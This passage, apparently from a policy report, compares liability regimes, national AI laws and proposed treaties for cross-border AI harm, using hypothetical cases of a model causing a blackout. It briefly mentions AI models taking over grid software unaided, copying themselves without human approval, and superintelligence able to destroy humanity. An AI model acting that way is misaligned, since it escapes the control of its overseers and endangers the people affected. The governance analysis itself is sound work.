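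Most of the other recent proposals would make companies pay under national law. Tran's *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (2025) proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme for people injured by products that companies are testing under a regulator's supervision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares no-fault compensation with ordinary lawsuits and with immunity for companies that accept audits. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes their frontier models cause.

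The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports compulsory insurance. Tran cites a November 2025 *Financial Times* report in which he called on governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style cover. Existing policies may already cover ordinary losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect them to cover most or all of the AI problems seen so far. National schemes like these could help State B's victims if they were open to foreigners and the company had enough money or cover, but none of them obliges State A to pay State B.

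A proposal from 2017 does make states pay, though it concerns cyberattacks in general. Walton, in *Duties Owed*, starts from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers. The United States blamed North Korea, but it was hard to name a rule that North Korea had broken, because the attack seemed to fall short of both a use of force and unlawful intervention. Walton would fill this gap with the customary duty to prevent and repair cross-border harm, using two standards:

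- A state is absolutely liable for damage from attacks that are attributable to it. It can easily refrain from attacking, and even a well-designed attack may spread to computers it was not aimed at.
- For attacks by private groups on its territory, a state is liable only if it failed to use due diligence, since preventing other people's attacks is much harder.

Under this scheme, causing the damage is not in itself a wrongful act. The attacker first owes compensation, and the victim may take countermeasures only if the attacker refuses to pay. Walton hopes this will slow escalation. The scheme would also let a state pay without admitting wrongdoing, as the United States did when it compensated Pacific islanders for damage from its nuclear tests.

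Under this rule, if State A's military ran an AI program that struck the wrong network, State A could not plead honest mistake, and the program's autonomy would be irrelevant. The rule depends on a contested reading of customary international law, and Walton acknowledges that the legal scholar Alain Pellet finds no customary liability of this kind outside environmental law. The rule would also give states a reason to hide their role, because a state that hid it well enough would face only the easier standard of due diligence.

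### Dividing a loss of 100 million dollars

A satellite can have several launching states, because the Space Liability Convention counts the state that launches it, any state that procures the launch and the state whose territory or facility is used. These states know about each other before the launch and can agree on who will pay, but the countries involved in an AI system may have had no contact.

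Suppose a developer in one country publishes a general-purpose AI model. A firm in a second country retrains it to manage electricity networks. A power company in a third country uses this version to run its grid, on servers it rents in a fourth. The model then sends a power surge into a fifth country, burning out equipment worth $100 million. The table shows what each rule would make the first four states pay, in millions of dollars. It assumes that all four governments took reasonable care, except where noted.

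| Rule | Developer's state | Modifier's state | User's state | Server host's state | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Victim bears 100 |
| Due diligence, if the modifier's state ignored a warning that would have prevented the loss | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space rule, if only the developer's state counts as launching the model | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Space rule, if all four count and nobody can establish fault | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
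| Nuclear rule at its present amounts, with the user as operator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | User's insurer pays 100 |
| Nuclear rule with its layers scaled down to total 100, and the last layer split equally | 5 | 5 | 38 | 5 | User's insurer pays 47 |
| 2006 principles, if the user is insured for 30 and has no other assets | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | User's insurer pays 30 |
| Walton, if the user was a government unit and the surge was an attack | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
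| International fund, if the four states contribute 60, 5, 10 and 25 per cent according to their compute | 60 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 0 |

The victim recovers the full amount in every row except the first, but the share paid by the developer's state ranges from nothing to all of it. The equal split also carries a risk for each state, because under the space rule the victim could demand all 100 million from any one of the four and leave it to recover the rest from the others. The state hosting the servers might have to pay first, even if its government had never heard of the model.

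Developing countries raised a similar complaint when the International Law Commission worked on this subject. Pemmaraju recalls the gas disaster in Bhopal, India, at a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Governments in India's position objected to being held responsible for risks that a foreign company managed and that they had little means of assessing. A country that rents out data centres to foreign AI companies could make the same objection.

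The 2006 principles define the operator as whoever is "in command or control of the activity" when the accident happens. That points to the power company, which was closest to the accident but probably understood the model least. Channelling claims to the developer would place liability on a richer company that knows the model better, but it might let a careless modifier escape liability. Germany and Austria objected to nuclear channelling for much the same reason.

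For damage from the most capable models, it seems most sensible for the developer's state to pay first and then recover money from any other state or company at fault. Few countries host such developers, and those that do can require them to carry insurance as a condition of a licence. The case for making the developer's state pay first is weaker for a small model that its developer gave away years earlier and others have changed many times since.

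### Would such a system work?

The countries that would owe the most compensation have the least reason to join a liability convention. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Several European governments reserved the right to claim compensation, but none did. An AI convention without the United States and China would leave out the main developers.

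Supporters can reply that both superpowers joined the Space Liability Convention. Each launched satellites and could be hit by the other's, so a promise to pay for damage protected both. AI systems in each country could likewise cause damage in the other. But satellites were expected to cause damage only rarely, whereas AI systems run constantly in almost every country, and a government cannot easily estimate how much it might have to pay. A treaty limited to deaths and physical damage above a high threshold would be easier to accept, but it would not cover most victims of AI.

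Caps make liability more predictable, but they set it too low for a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which regards nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, points out that the American cap on nuclear liability does not limit the harm itself. If an AI disaster cost 100 billion dollars and the system paid out 1.5 billion, victims would get 1.5 cents for each dollar lost. A developer would also have little financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

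Even unlimited liability does not guarantee full compensation, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. Defenders of caps usually argue that caps make insurance available, and that insured money actually reaches victims. This is a good reason to cap what insurers must cover, but a poor reason to cap what a wealthy state owes. The Space Liability Convention has no cap, though it has never been tested by a very large claim. No compensation scheme is of much use after a disaster that leaves few survivors.

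Political harm is even harder to cover. The Space Liability Convention covers death, injury, damage to health and loss of property, so it would not apply to a flood of AI-generated lies before an election. Walton argues that non-physical damage can count if it is serious enough, since domestic courts already compensate people for noise and smells. If a court annuls an election, the government can add up the cost of holding another one, much as Canada added up the cost of its search for debris. But it cannot calculate the cost of voters' loss of trust in the result in the same way, and a hostile government might willingly pay for a second election in return for the disruption.

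## How national AI laws differ from rules that bind states

National AI laws mostly set out companies' obligations to a government, whereas the rules on state responsibility cover obligations between states. Suppose State A had passed a strict AI law, with licences, inspectors and heavy fines, before the blackout in State B. If the company broke that law, State A's regulator could fine it, but the money would go to State A's treasury. State B could neither make the regulator act nor claim a share of the fine.

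Under article 3 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, international law alone determines whether a state has committed an internationally wrongful act. A state could therefore comply fully with its own AI statute and still owe another state reparation. It could also fail to enforce that statute, for instance by not following up on late reports, without breaching an obligation to another state.

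Even so, most binding rules written specifically for AI are national or, in Europe's case, regional. The table compares the main texts governments have adopted.

| Text | Who is bound | Who checks | Penalty | Military and intelligence uses | Foreign victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules on general-purpose models) | Companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they are based | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Excluded | No right to compensation under the Act |
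| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Companies offering services to the public in mainland China | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Warnings, suspension, and fines under other laws | Outside the measures unless offered to the public | No specific claim |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | The state's emergency office receives reports and its attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk | No claim for damage |
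| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, and developers that volunteer | The National Security Agency decides which models qualify | None for developers that decline | Protects government networks but does not limit military use | No enforceable rights against the US government |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors that the companies hire | None announced | Concerns the companies' own controls | No claim |
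| Council of Europe Framework Convention | States that ratify it, once it is in force | A conference of the member states | None | Defence excluded, national security exempt | Only through national remedies |

### The European Union

The AI Act of 2024 is the most demanding of these texts for companies. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine model providers followed a year later. A company with worldwide sales of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion.

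The EU AI Act applies to an American or Chinese company that sells a model in the EU, and to some foreign firms whose systems produce output used there. However, it mainly protects people in Europe. Providers have to assess systemic risks "at Union level", so this duty probably would not cover a model that endangered only Kenya's power grid.

The Act's incident reporting rules may also miss some intrusions, because they define a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may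 be part of the reason.

The exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes covers private contractors as well as ministries, if the system is used only for those purposes. A company that sells the same system to a bank and an army still has to comply with the law for the bank's use.

The EU has also postponed the Act's "high-risk" rules, which cover AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus deferred these rules by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Governments outside the EU had no vote on the delay. The Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026 as planned.

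Compensation has to come from other laws. The Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025. However, a revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets individuals claim for injuries from defective products without proving negligence. A patient in State B might be able to use it against a company in the EU, but State B's government could not use it to recover the cost of its transformers.

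### China

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service offered to its public. Measures in force since August 2023 require providers to keep content in line with "core socialist values". Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in force since January 2026 raised the top fine for the worst network security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

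These rules give the government considerable power over companies, but the 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that served only foreign customers would be exempt, even though its mistakes would mostly hurt foreigners. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces.

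### The United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so California's SB 53 matters more than a state law normally would. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the law is already in force with its own definitions and penalties. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for large developers.

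CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the US federal government has opposed state laws of this kind. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on US state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in June 2026. The order sets up a classified process to identify models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

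In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with Trump. The companies promised internal controls, external audits and board committees to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text allows for its steps to be made law later. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

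Under the accord, the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but they have not agreed when the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Companies that choose and pay their own auditors and face no penalty are not accountable in Grant and Keohane's sense, though the audits could still uncover problems. The Atlantic Council concludes in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

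Congress is considering much stronger measures, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far the regulator could go:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
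- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff introduced this bill on 3 December. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, though independent organisations would again do the checking.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to come into effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

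The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could help State B's victims if "third parties" includes people abroad. American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the final text would need to address foreign injuries explicitly.

### What a strict national law leaves out

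Even if Congress passed the strongest of these bills, other countries would still have little protection against the American government. A regulator that can fine OpenAI is unlikely to have the authority to fine the navy, and such a fine would only move money between parts of the government. The EU's law takes a cautious approach to fining public bodies, letting each member state decide how far to fine public authorities and capping fines on EU institutions at €1.5 million.

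Foreign victims who sue a government usually face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not judge another country's official acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing lawsuits over Nazi war crimes, some of them committed in Italy, and that the gravity of the crimes did not affect that immunity.

Immunity has exceptions, most commonly for commercial dealings and for some injuries in the country where the court sits. Whether they cover cyber operations is uncertain. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a case by a man in Maryland who accused Ethiopia of infecting his computer with spyware. The court reasoned that the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States, because Ethiopia had planned and directed the operation from abroad. In 2022, however, the High Court in London allowed a Saudi dissident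 to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. China long treated foreign states as completely immune, but since January 2024 it has allowed some claims for physical injury and damage on its territory.

If State A's military caused the blackout, a hospital in State B would therefore have a better chance under the London court's approach than under the American one. Suing in State A's own courts might not help. The American statute that allows negligence claims against the federal government, for example, excludes any claim that arises in a foreign country.

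Private developers do not normally have immunity, so victims have a more realistic claim against them than against a state. Duball describes a class action in California against OpenAI over a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. But a court can decide that a case should be heard elsewhere. An American judge sent the Bhopal victims' claims against Union Carbide to India, where the government settled them for $470 million in 1989, more than four years after the disaster.

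Governments can also repeal their own rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Rules for the military are just as easy to change. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 presidential memorandum that replaced Biden's policy on national security AI and ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It also ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. That threatens suppliers' terms of use, which are one of the few outside restraints on military AI.

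Competition makes governments more likely to repeal national AI laws. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the accord, Trump described AI as a race between the United States and China with no second place. A government with that view will find it hard to keep a costly safety rule after its rival drops a similar one. States can leave treaties too, but a treaty usually requires them to give notice and lets each side make its restraint conditional on the other's. Such reciprocal restraint is probably the best reason to want a treaty, although it works only if each side can tell what the other is doing.

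### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law tries to combine the two approaches by obliging states to have adequate national law. It opened for signature in September 2024. A framework convention sets general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, but other states can also join the convention.

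The Convention requires states to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. States must assess and reduce risks, provide remedies for violations, set up independent oversight and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the same duties or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". That choice made it easier for countries with different legal systems to sign, but it leaves governments a lot of freedom in how they regulate the companies most likely to build frontier models.

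The Convention does not cover national defence at all. States also need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. This exemption would probably cover an intelligence service's use of AI to break into foreign networks.

Each member state must report to the Convention's conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot impose fines. States are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and the Convention does not give an international court automatic jurisdiction over those disputes.

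The Convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China has not signed. None of the signatories had ratified it by September 2025, a year after it opened for signature. Signing alone does not make a state a party, so the signatories were not yet obliged to carry out the treaty's duties.

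If State A ratified the Convention and then left its AI companies entirely unregulated, other members could say it was breaking a treaty. This would be an improvement on voluntary principles for dealing with cross-border harm. But the Convention mainly covers how a government protects the people under its own authority, and it has no procedure for State B to claim the cost of a blackout.

### The case for relying on national law

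Supporters of national regulation can point out that the EU can fine a foreign developer without that developer's government ratifying a treaty. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may find it cheaper to use the same safety procedures everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". OpenAI notes in its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which Khan annotates, that American companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A treaty with the same content would have needed agreement from the White House, which opposes binding rules.

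National laws also take less time to make. California passed SB 53 in one year, while governments took almost eighteen years to bring the latest international nuclear liability amounts into force.

Market access gives national law strong leverage over commercial developers, and for now national law does more than any treaty to control them. But this leverage works only on those who want to sell in the market. Meta declined to sign the EU code, though the AI Act's duties apply to it anyway. A developer could keep a model out of Europe and sell it everywhere else, and armies don't depend on European customers. Governments with large markets also protect their own populations first. A small country has no comparable leverage over foreign developers and may need a treaty most.

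### What a treaty could take from national law

National authorities would have to carry out any treaty on AI. Since the *Alabama* arbitration, a lack of domestic legal powers has been a poor excuse for failing to meet an international obligation, so a government that promised other states to prevent dangerous AI releases would need the power to stop one. The licensing system in the MONITOR Act would provide that power, which Executive Order 14409 does not. A treaty that limited how fast AI capabilities could grow would need a law closer to the SAFE AI Act.

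It would also need regulators that other governments trust. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, is an obvious candidate in the United States, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff are reporting informally to a White House office. China would have little reason to accept a report that found no problems with an American model if it came from officials who answer to the president, and Washington would have the same objection to a report from a Chinese ministry. Some proposals address this problem by having an international body certify national regulators.

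Reporting laws could supply much of the data. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the original July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have required incident reports within 72 hours and created a public registry of large frontier developers. It would also have required developers to disclose their owners. If a company's model attacked hospitals in another country, this disclosure would help the country's government find out who controls the company, provided the treaty obliged regulators to share what they learn.

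Khan finds that the American state laws, the EU code and the voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. At present, data reported under them would not be compatible. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but at half of California's threshold for a frontier model. A treaty could fairly easily set a single threshold, but agreeing on how to test for the worst dangers is harder. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI that improves itself, so two honest regulators could examine the same model and disagree about whether it was safe to release.

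## Proposed treaties and international agencies

Researchers, lawyers and campaigners have proposed several international agreements on dangerous AI. The proposals differ mainly over who decides what counts as dangerous. Some set a limit on training in advance, while others leave the decision to auditors, national regulators or later negotiations. Governments have not adopted any of them.

A second hypothetical case helps to compare them. The company in State A plans to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a successor to the model behind State B's blackout. The new model does not exist yet, so it has not harmed anyone. Under existing law, State B could argue that State A must assess the risk, but it would struggle to show that State A must stop the training.

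### A ban on superintelligence

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in California, and has two versions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) is on the website of a 2025 book that argues for halting the race to superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) came out in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the November version, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

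Both versions define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce such a system, so the drafts limit compute instead:

- **Above 10^24 FLOP.** Training is banned.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.** The state must report the run before it starts. In the website version, silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval. In the November version, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
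- **Below 10^22 FLOP.** Anyone may train a model without asking.
- **Models that already exist.** Developers may train them further, but only up to another 10^23 FLOP.

The company's planned run is 50 times over the limit. State A would have to stop it, because each member promises "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the thresholds. This looks stricter than due diligence, because State A would apparently be in breach as soon as the run crossed 10^24 FLOP, however good its regulator was. State B would not have to prove that the company acted for the government, or that anyone had suffered damage. The drafts also presume that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so other states would not have to argue about motives.

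The limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The agency could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

To make the limit enforceable, each state would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The threshold of 16 is based on the training limits. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

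The drafts also restrict research, including work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, training spread over many small sites, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The If Anyone Builds It draft would have the agency classify each activity as controlled or banned, and would forbid states from funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Inspectors could interview researchers and be stationed inside high-risk organisations. Such monitoring is more feasible than it sounds because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, but the wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the main AI conferences.

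If State B suspected a breach, State A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The agency's council could then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or make State A give up chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities, even in a country that never joined. The website version acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law. This matters most for the clause on attacks, because members can agree among themselves not to treat such an attack as aggression, but they cannot waive a non-member's protection under the UN Charter.

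A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its registered chips and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that a draft agreement should be ready when they do. In the meantime, governments could start with transparency measures and add restrictions in stages. A contingency plan is sensible, but this one offers little guidance on what governments would accept today.

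Critics also worry that the tracking of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The drafters accept some of that risk but argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

### A pause when auditors find too much risk

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more permissive arrangement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security against theft and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

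The company in State A could therefore begin its training run and might be allowed to finish it. If auditors found halfway through that the model could take over grid software unaided, the institutes could stop the training before the company had anything to sell. State A would be in breach if it let the company continue.

Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to test a model reliably. Small changes to the wording of a test can alter the result considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every way in which a model might cause harm. They cite the British institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology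 may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

The proposed conditional treaty would not rely on model tests alone. A company with poor security or careless management could fail its audit even if its model seemed fine, and the treaty could adopt better tests as researchers develop them. This helps, but someone still has to decide the doubtful cases. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a global limit on compute, would require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. Present tests are so weak that whoever has the burden of proof will usually fail to meet it. If the institutes must show that a model is dangerous, most training runs will continue, and if the company must show that it is safe, the conditional treaty starts to resemble a ban.

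The institutes also belong to governments, which raises the same doubts about independence as CAISI's ties to the White House. China was not a founding member of the existing network, and its government would give little weight to a pause order from it. The network might also never order a pause to a project that the American government favoured.

### Certified regulators and controlled chips

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries and leave each country to supervise its own companies. It would check whether each country's regulator met agreed standards, but would not examine companies' models itself. If a country failed, other members would refuse to import goods whose production relied on its AI, and could also stop selling it specialised chips. The group borrowed this approach from civil aviation, shipping and the fight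 against money laundering.

Certification suits governments that do not want foreign inspectors inside their companies. But a regulator that appears strong may do very little, so State A might keep its certificate while the company trained a dangerous model. The group responds largely by citing precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee their airlines, and the United States can refuse new routes to airlines from countries with inadequate oversight. However, failures in aviation are easier to detect because aircraft crash, whereas a lax AI regulator might go unnoticed for years. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply if State A's navy trained the model.

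*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies more heavily on chips. Governments would first tighten their own rules, moving from notification of large training runs towards risk assessments and perhaps prior approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, giving countries a reason to join besides fear.

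A Secure Chips Agreement would penalise countries without a certified system of regulation by barring them from importing the most advanced AI chips. Belfield proposes introducing the agreement gradually, starting with a unique identity number and a registry entry for each chip, followed by ownership records, random audits and security features on the chips. A state could leave, but it would then have to make its own chips or rely on old ones.

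The plan depends on better AI continuing to require more compute. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less attractive if progress from extra compute stalled, if developers found much more efficient methods or if they learned to spread training across many sites. In defence of the plan, he estimates that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030, which would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and about five gigawatts of power. No small company could pay for such a run or hide it. Many steps in the chip supply chain also have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

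That answer is good for most countries but weaker for China, whose companies already make AI chips. An import ban can delay a country with its own chip industry, but it also gives that industry guaranteed customers. Belfield's companion proposal, for the United States and its allies to train frontier models jointly, leaves agreements with adversaries until the final phase, when an adversary might need few foreign chips.

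### Framework conventions and red lines

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas consider a framework convention on AI, an approach that has had mixed results in environmental law. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer led to a protocol with binding limits about two and a half years later. The 1992 climate convention also led to one, but that protocol did not enter into force until 2005. If AI followed the climate timetable, companies would train many generations of models before the first binding limit applied.

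Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid with a wide scope and specific obligations from the start on points where states already agree. This might save several years, but it can do little about the points on which states disagree, which probably include every restriction that would affect the company's new model. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) asks whether international law should govern AI at all, even if some form of international governance is desirable.

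More than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to have robust enforcement working by then. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval.

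The organisers did not draft a treaty, and critics can fairly say that a red line means little until someone defines it. For example, it is hard to say when help with computer security becomes help with an attack. The organisers reply that governments could build on existing international frameworks and on promises that companies have already made.

By early December 2026, the call's end-of-2026 deadline was less than four weeks away. Tanner and colleagues describe the July session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together, but the Dialogue is for discussion and does not negotiate treaties. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published that month, still called for a conversation about whether the most dangerous capabilities should be off-limits. Governments could still announce a list of red lines before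 the new year, but they could hardly set up the working enforcement that the call also demanded by then.

The table sets out the main terms of these proposals.

| Proposal | What triggers it | What it requires | Who checks | Main consequence | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ban (two versions) | Training above 10^22 FLOP, large groups of chips, restricted research | No training above 10^24 FLOP | An agency open to all states, or a body under the United States and China | Sanctions, loss of chips, force as a last resort | In the website version, 12 months' notice and no more advanced chips |
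| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training above a compute threshold | Audits of models, security and management | A network of AI safety institutes | A pause in development | Depends on the final text |
| Belfield's agency and chips agreement | Frontier training and imports of advanced chips | Certified national regulation | International AI Agency | No imports of advanced chips | Loss of chip imports |
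| Trager's certification | Civilian AI regulation below the agreed standard | An adequate national regulator | A body that certifies countries | Trade restrictions | Loss of certified status |
| Villalobos and Maas's framework convention | Joining the convention, then each protocol | General duties, with some specific ones from the start | Depends on the protocols | Depends on the protocols | Depends on the final text |
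| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A listed use or behaviour | A ban on it | Left to governments | Left to governments | Left to governments |

### How long a compute limit would last

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would weaken as researchers found ways to train models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The next table applies that rate to a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today and shows how long 16 H100 chips would take to train it.

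| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

After four years, someone could train a model at the present ban's threshold in nine days, on chips that the treaty did not require anyone to register. A few months later, they would not have to report the run. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

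This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. The figures in the table would stop falling if the restrictions worked, but if they worked only partly, the agency would have to keep lowering the limit. The agency's head could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The website version requires only a majority of the council, whereas the November version lets either the United States or China block the cut, so if the limit had to fall threefold every year, both governments would have to consent each time.

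Other proposals set very different compute thresholds. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would regulate models above 10^21 FLOP, Trager's group above 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI above 10^25. The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. State A's company would exceed all these limits but remain below the 10^26 FLOP that Belfield describes as the emerging standard for national regulation.

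Belfield also expects his threshold to rise over time so that it covers only the few largest projects, whereas MIRI's would have to fall. A rising threshold keeps regulators' workload manageable, and it makes sense if the main worry is systems nobody has built before. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, more developers could reach that level each year without supervision. A treaty could use a rising threshold for intensive audits and a lower, falling one for basic reporting.

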